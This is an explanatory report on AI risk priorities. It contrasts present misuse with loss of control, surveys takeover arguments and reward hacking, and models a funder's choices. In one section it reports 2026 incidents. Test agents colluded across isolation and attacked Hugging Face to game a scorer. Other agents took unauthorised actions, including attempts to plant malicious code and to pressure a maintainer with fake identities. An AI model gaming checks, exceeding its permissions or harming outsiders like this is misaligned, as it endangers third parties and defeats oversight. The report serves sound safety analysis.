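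The main opposing view comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that how soon AI has major effects depends on its most aggressive users, not its most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction software, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The *AI 2027* scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt advanced AI quickly.

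They also reject the idea that progress must take decades because AI needs real-world experience. Self-driving cars took that long, but a teenager learns to drive in months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could progress much faster. To argue for precaution, they recall people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because the worst case depended on unproven assumptions. They think great uncertainty does not justify acting as if the danger were zero.

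Narayanan and Kapoor made the disputed prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased charitable donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because many donors are glad to give even though it costs them money.

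The two sides set out what they agree on in November 2025. In the joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team, the dividing line is "strong AGI", a system that could do virtually everything that top human experts can do through a computer, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until such a system exists, and that one developed and deployed within the next decade would not be. They also agree on several practical points:

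- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not rely on it as the only defence.
- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what companies are doing.
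- A rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous.

They also think that the spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it. Their remaining dispute affects more drastic measures. A halt to training would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit if strong AGI is decades away, but if it is only a few years away, resilience built at the usual speed of public works may come too late.

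### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a leading company can help only until open-weight models catch up. The most recent British estimate put them four to six months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on a broad measure of capability. Averages can mislead, because an open model may match the leader at programming but lag further behind in biology.

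If an open model catches up with the leading company in five months, restricting only that company gives defenders five months to prepare. That is enough time to repair widely used software if the repairs take four months, but only about a fifth of the time needed to install better air filters if that takes two years. The same delay can therefore help a lot against cyberattacks and rather little against a pandemic, unless the restriction also applies to open models.

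Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model before they release it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for a small open model. The model resisted substantial later attempts to train that knowledge back in, with no noticeable loss of general ability. But it could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. The method also helps only if developers choose to use it or governments can make them.

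### The vulnerable world and the danger of too much control

If restriction fails because too many people can obtain a dangerous technology, the only option left might seem to be monitoring those people. Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Some people would want to use one, and ordinary policing could not stop them all.

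He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. That would require police who could stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and a way to settle the most serious problems between states. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

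Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledged that such a system could help a tyrant. His threshold for devastation, such as the death of 15% of the world's people, is also well below an existential catastrophe. Accepting permanent worldwide surveillance to prevent a disaster that society could recover from might therefore create the conditions for inescapable oppression.

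Another argument against strict control is that power over AI is already concentrated. According to Stanciuc, Türk told the UN Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. Licences that only the largest companies could obtain might strengthen their position. But if everyone were free to train anything, the first group to gain a decisive advantage could use it without supervision.

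Some controls give governments much more power than others. Screening DNA orders means checking the customers of a limited number of suppliers, and inspecting data centres means visiting large industrial sites. Neither requires officials to read everyone's messages. If experts are right that biological safeguards and screening together could cut the risk of a large epidemic by about two-thirds, controls of this kind are worth trying before anything resembling Bostrom's device. Legislators can further reduce the risk of abuse by letting courts review the controls and making them expire unless parliament renews them.

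## Deciding whether present misuse should come first

A parliament that spends its spring session on sexual deepfakes may not reach a bill on testing advanced models until the autumn, and money a funder spends on one problem is not available for the other. People who take every danger described so far seriously can therefore disagree about where to start. Some would start with AI systems that escape control, and others with the people AI already harms. A third group thinks the same institutions can largely handle both problems.

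### The case for putting loss of control first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most uncompromising version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

1. Engineers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers.
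2. A system trained for one thing can end up pursuing another. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
3. Companies want systems that keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. For almost any goal, it helps to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching the system off.
4. A system far more capable than humans could overpower them, perhaps by methods that nobody had thought of.
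5. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to do this. Their methods must then work the first time on a stronger system, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it.

These steps would be the same even if every user of such a system were honest, so catching every fraudster would not reduce the danger. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

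The second and fifth steps are the easiest to dispute. The sweetener example shows that goals can drift, but most people still eat enough to live, so partial drift need not be fatal. The fifth step assumes a sharp divide between weak and dangerous systems. If abilities grow gradually, developers could learn from failures that do limited damage.

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion with less certainty and more evidence from current systems. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He made his case in the three Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026. Wiblin (2026) reproduces them in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By this he means that AI systems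 pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person opposing the US military.

His argument starts with how developers reward models for high scores. Sometimes a model finds a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares this to a pupil who gets the answers to a test instead of learning the subject. Christiano says penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

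He then argues that systems could soon become much more capable because AI is beginning to speed up AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and about 40% now. He also believes AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. If machine learning progressed the same way, he thinks billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

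Slowing down partway through this process might be hard. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes Christiano's worry that companies would not notice trouble in time. Their security is also weak, so someone might steal a powerful system that a company held back for safety reasons. This part of his argument gives people who want to deal with loss of control first a reason to care about theft as well.

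Christiano stresses that any probability is a subjective opinion. He compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, but only for a world that builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. Infobae reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

Researchers have observed reward hacking many times, whereas a takeover is an extrapolation from those observations. Christiano considers this summer's attack on the company Hugging Face, described below, close to the pattern of a takeover attempt. In Wiblin's summary, the attack mainly lacked agents that treated humans as obstacles and had an ambition to take over completely. A sceptic could fairly answer that those two features are what would make it a takeover.

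### The case for starting with people harmed now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, replied with two colleagues. They argued that the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing. They cited the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws to make companies disclose how they train their systems and answer for what those systems produce.

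The argument also concerns investment and legal liability, not only press coverage. A company that calls its product a possible danger to humanity is also calling it extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Attention then moves to systems that nobody has built, about which the company's own experts know most, and away from products for which a court could hold it liable today. There is some evidence of a gap between public statements and lobbying. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to license powerful models. A month later *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken rules that would have applied to its existing systems.

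*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the focus on extinction attracts investment to the digital economy of rich countries while overlooking suffering in poorer ones. It cites campaigns of false information in Kenya that predate today's language models. More generally, the editors of *Nature* called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" in 2023, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

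The claim about motives is weaker than the claim about priorities. A warning can be true even if it suits a company. Yann LeCun, who is as sceptical of extinction as any of these critics, thinks the warnings hurt the industry. He calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" in Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Many people who give these warnings now also want a halt to training, which would cost developers a great deal. But if extinction talk crowds out action for present victims, it does so whatever the speakers' motives.

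### Testing whether extinction talk distracts people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk from AI reduces concern about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

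In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks from AI, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

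The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The p-value, adjusted for the many comparisons in the study, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
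| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
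| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should fall. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the drop was not quite statistically significant. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

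Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which suggests that a scale from 1 to 10 is too coarse for outcomes as different as job losses and extinction.

These experiments can't show how extinction talk affects budgets or legislation. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a minister who gives one programme more money has to find the money somewhere. Participants also read only a few headlines once, whereas officials hear the same warnings for years from advisers and companies. Some of the experiments also included questions about petitions and policies, but Hoes and Gilardi base their test of distraction on how participants rated the dangers.

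Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which could support the distraction argument. But the institute also took on another present harm, gaining a team on criminal misuse whose subjects include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. A better test would compare what similar governments spent on each danger before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

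Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to win support for any law. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement. They blame people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty picturing exponential growth, and they find that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. This objection differs from Gebru and Bender's, because warnings that hardly move people are unlikely to distract them.

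### The case for institutions that serve both ends

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), argued that the usual division between present and future concerns mixes up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how long its effects will last, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" would not fit well if a government used today's facial recognition to make itself permanent, because the technology already exists but its effects would be long-lasting, uncertain and extreme.

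Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also connects the two concerns, because it holds that present harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe, but this helps only people who accept the hypothesis. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, requires less agreement. It applies an idea from legal theory, that people can agree to a measure for different reasons without resolving their deeper dispute. For example, a campaigner against deepfakes and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could both support independent audits.

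Gilardi, too, told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims more broadly that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. Gilardi's experiments are compatible with this claim but do not establish it, since most of the increases in concern about immediate harm could be due to chance.

### Agents that entered real systems in 2026

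The case for joint institutions is stronger if misuse and loss of control are becoming hard to tell apart. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit software weaknesses when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could remove non-public information from their report.

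Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass their work anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but most of those active at the time still joined it. A minority refused, according to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*.

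Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, which had begun three days earlier, and found no resulting harm.

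These attacks were accidents in which a system acted against its operators' wishes for days. They were not misuse, because no one at OpenAI or AISI wanted them. They also don't quite fit the definition of loss of control used here, because people were able to stop the agents once they noticed. A more capable system might have been harder to stop.

Who is behind an attack makes little difference to the target. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code would have been right to reject it from a criminal too. The developer's safeguards against criminal use might also have prevented some of the agents' actions, but AISI had switched them off, as in its other cyber tests.

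The distinction between misuse and accident still matters when deciding who is responsible for the damage. Police look for a person who intended a crime, while a regulator asks whether the developer took reasonable care. Some future cases may be difficult for both. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent breaks into the competitor's network. Whether that is misuse or an accident depends on what the company expected, and the company could easily deny expecting a break-in.

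### LeCun's reading and the replies to it

LeCun sees no sign of danger to humanity in these incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software, and calls the incidents "totally preventable".

Others have related explanations. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to calling an agent reckless, because its developer chose the goals, incentives and tests. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she warns that this language leads people to look to alignment research for a remedy and forget testing duties and liability. The economist Daron Acemoglu blames training that relentlessly optimises crude measures such as completed tasks and user approval. In The Korea Times'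 *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), he proposes simplifying those measures and building systems for narrower purposes.

LeCun is right that better containment would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack. But they say the problem of controlling AI agents is still unsolved, and methods will have to improve as agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

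His explanation fits the British case less well. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. Some runs contained a mistake that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but agents also acted this way in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI's agents did not do exactly what OpenAI had asked either, because they tried to fake exploiting the particular weaknesses it wanted them to exploit.

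An engineering failure can also be a loss of control, just as a dam that bursts because its owner neglected repairs still floods the valley. LeCun's reading does affect the forecast, though. If poor containment explains most of the problem, such incidents should become rare at companies that fix it, but Christiano's explanation will look stronger if agents keep finding ways around good containment.

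One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured by the same facts, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to do serious harm, so people learned of the problem while it was still small. That supports the view that abilities grow gradually enough for developers to learn from failures, though it doesn't guarantee that the next failure will be as visible.

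### Which measures help with both

The claim that the same institutions serve both purposes is easier to judge one measure at a time. The sorting below is original to this report.

| Measure | Against present misuse | Against loss of control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Helps | Helps | Has to cover internal tests as well as released products |
| Independent testing | Helps | Helps | Has to begin before a company uses the model internally |
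| Liability for what agents do | Helps | Helps | No court could award damages after an extinction |
| Protecting model files from theft | Helps | Helps | Irrelevant to models that anyone can download |
| Screening DNA orders | Helps | Helps a little | Blocks only one route, though it works whoever places the order |
| Removing sexual images quickly | Helps | No effect | Acts after the images exist |
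| Containing and monitoring agents inside companies | Little effect | Helps | Does not reach criminals who run their own models |
| Alignment research | Little effect | Helps if it succeeds | May not succeed in time |
| A halt to training | Little effect | Helps while it lasts | Leaves existing models in use |

Measures that help with both present misuse and threats to human survival mostly reveal what AI systems do or make someone responsible for it. More specialised measures act directly on a particular harm. The argument for joint institutions is therefore sound but limited, because someone still has to remove the images that harm a victim, and auditing a dangerous system does not make it safe.

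Whether a shared measure works for both also depends on its details, such as whether it covers incidents during testing. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. METR wants independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A regulator could use the same powers to examine why a chatbot helped a fraudster, but it would need different specialists.

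Investigators also need to be free to publish. Infobae quotes Christiano as saying that three METR researchers spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish their results. In a discussion of the Hugging Face inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a reader asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as America's transport accident investigators, and for the law to require this if companies refuse.

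A person's main fear doesn't always predict which measures they support. Stephen Casper, who will soon join Harvard as a professor of public policy, worries little about rogue superintelligence and more about a few companies holding enormous power. He supports a pause, but in Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he also says he wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. To someone with his concerns, a perfectly obedient system controlled by one company could be part of the danger.

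### One funder and three proposals

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and three proposals that each cost that much. The figures in this example are invented, except the world population of about 8 billion.

- Victim support would help 20,000 people remove sexual images or recover from AI fraud. The foundation values each case at 1% of a life saved, so the total is worth 200 lives.
- Independent testing would prevent half as much present harm, worth 100 lives. It would also cut the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by two parts in a million.
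- Alignment research would do nothing for present victims. It has a 10% chance of success, and success would cut the risk by 30 parts in a million, so the expected cut is three parts in a million.

The value of each proposal, measured in lives, is:

value = present benefit + 8 billion × risk of catastrophe × expected cut in that risk

If the risk is 1%, testing is worth 100 + 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.000002, or 260 lives. The table changes one assumption at a time.

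| Assumption | Victim support | Independent testing | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, with a 1% risk | 200 | **260** | 240 |
| The risk is 0.1% | **200** | 116 | 24 |
| The risk is 10% | 200 | 1,700 | **2,400** |
| Each victim's case is worth 5% of a life | **1,000** | 660 | 240 |
| Developers have only a 50% chance of admitting the testers | 200 | 130 | **240** |
| Half the risk falls before the research is finished | 200 | **260** | 120 |
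| Present harm also raises the risk of catastrophe | 280 | **300** | 240 |

With the other starting figures unchanged, victim support comes first if the risk is below about 0.6%, testing if it is between 0.6% and 1.25%, and research if it is higher. The ranking also depends on how much each grant would reduce the risk, so people can't settle it by arguing only about the probability of doom. If each grant reduced the risk by a tenth as much as assumed, the results would be the same as for a risk of 0.1%.

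In the row on timing, a short deadline makes the danger more urgent but slow research less useful, so people who expect a takeover soon may do better to fund testing instead. In the last row, each of the 20,000 cases slightly weakens society, and preventing them all cuts the risk by one part in a million. This is a very simple form of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Under it, victim support ranks above research but not above testing, which prevents some of the same harm.

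The value of the research proposal depends especially heavily on its chance of success. If that chance were 11% instead of 10%, research would be worth 264 lives and would overtake testing. Christiano put his own institute's chance closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. That could mean anything up to 30%, at which point research would be worth 720 lives. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect less from research, since they think extra money does more good in controlling agents than in aligning them, and Casper might give it a negative value.

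The ranking depends on values as much as on forecasts. If the foundation also counted the people who would be born in later centuries if humanity survived, and they outnumbered today's population a hundred to one, the risk-reducing proposals would be worth thousands of lives, while victim support would still be worth 200. Someone who rejects that way of counting, or who thinks a foundation has a stronger duty to help identifiable victims than to reduce a risk by a tiny amount, can rank victim support first without disputing any fact about AI.

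The foundation may be able to split the grant between testing and research. If half the money buys 70% of a proposal's value, because the most useful work comes first, the split is worth 0.7 × (260 + 240), or 350 lives, which is more than any single proposal is worth under the starting figures. Before signing anything, the foundation could also ask developers whether they will commit in writing to giving the testers access. Asking takes almost no effort, and the answer could move testing from first place to last.
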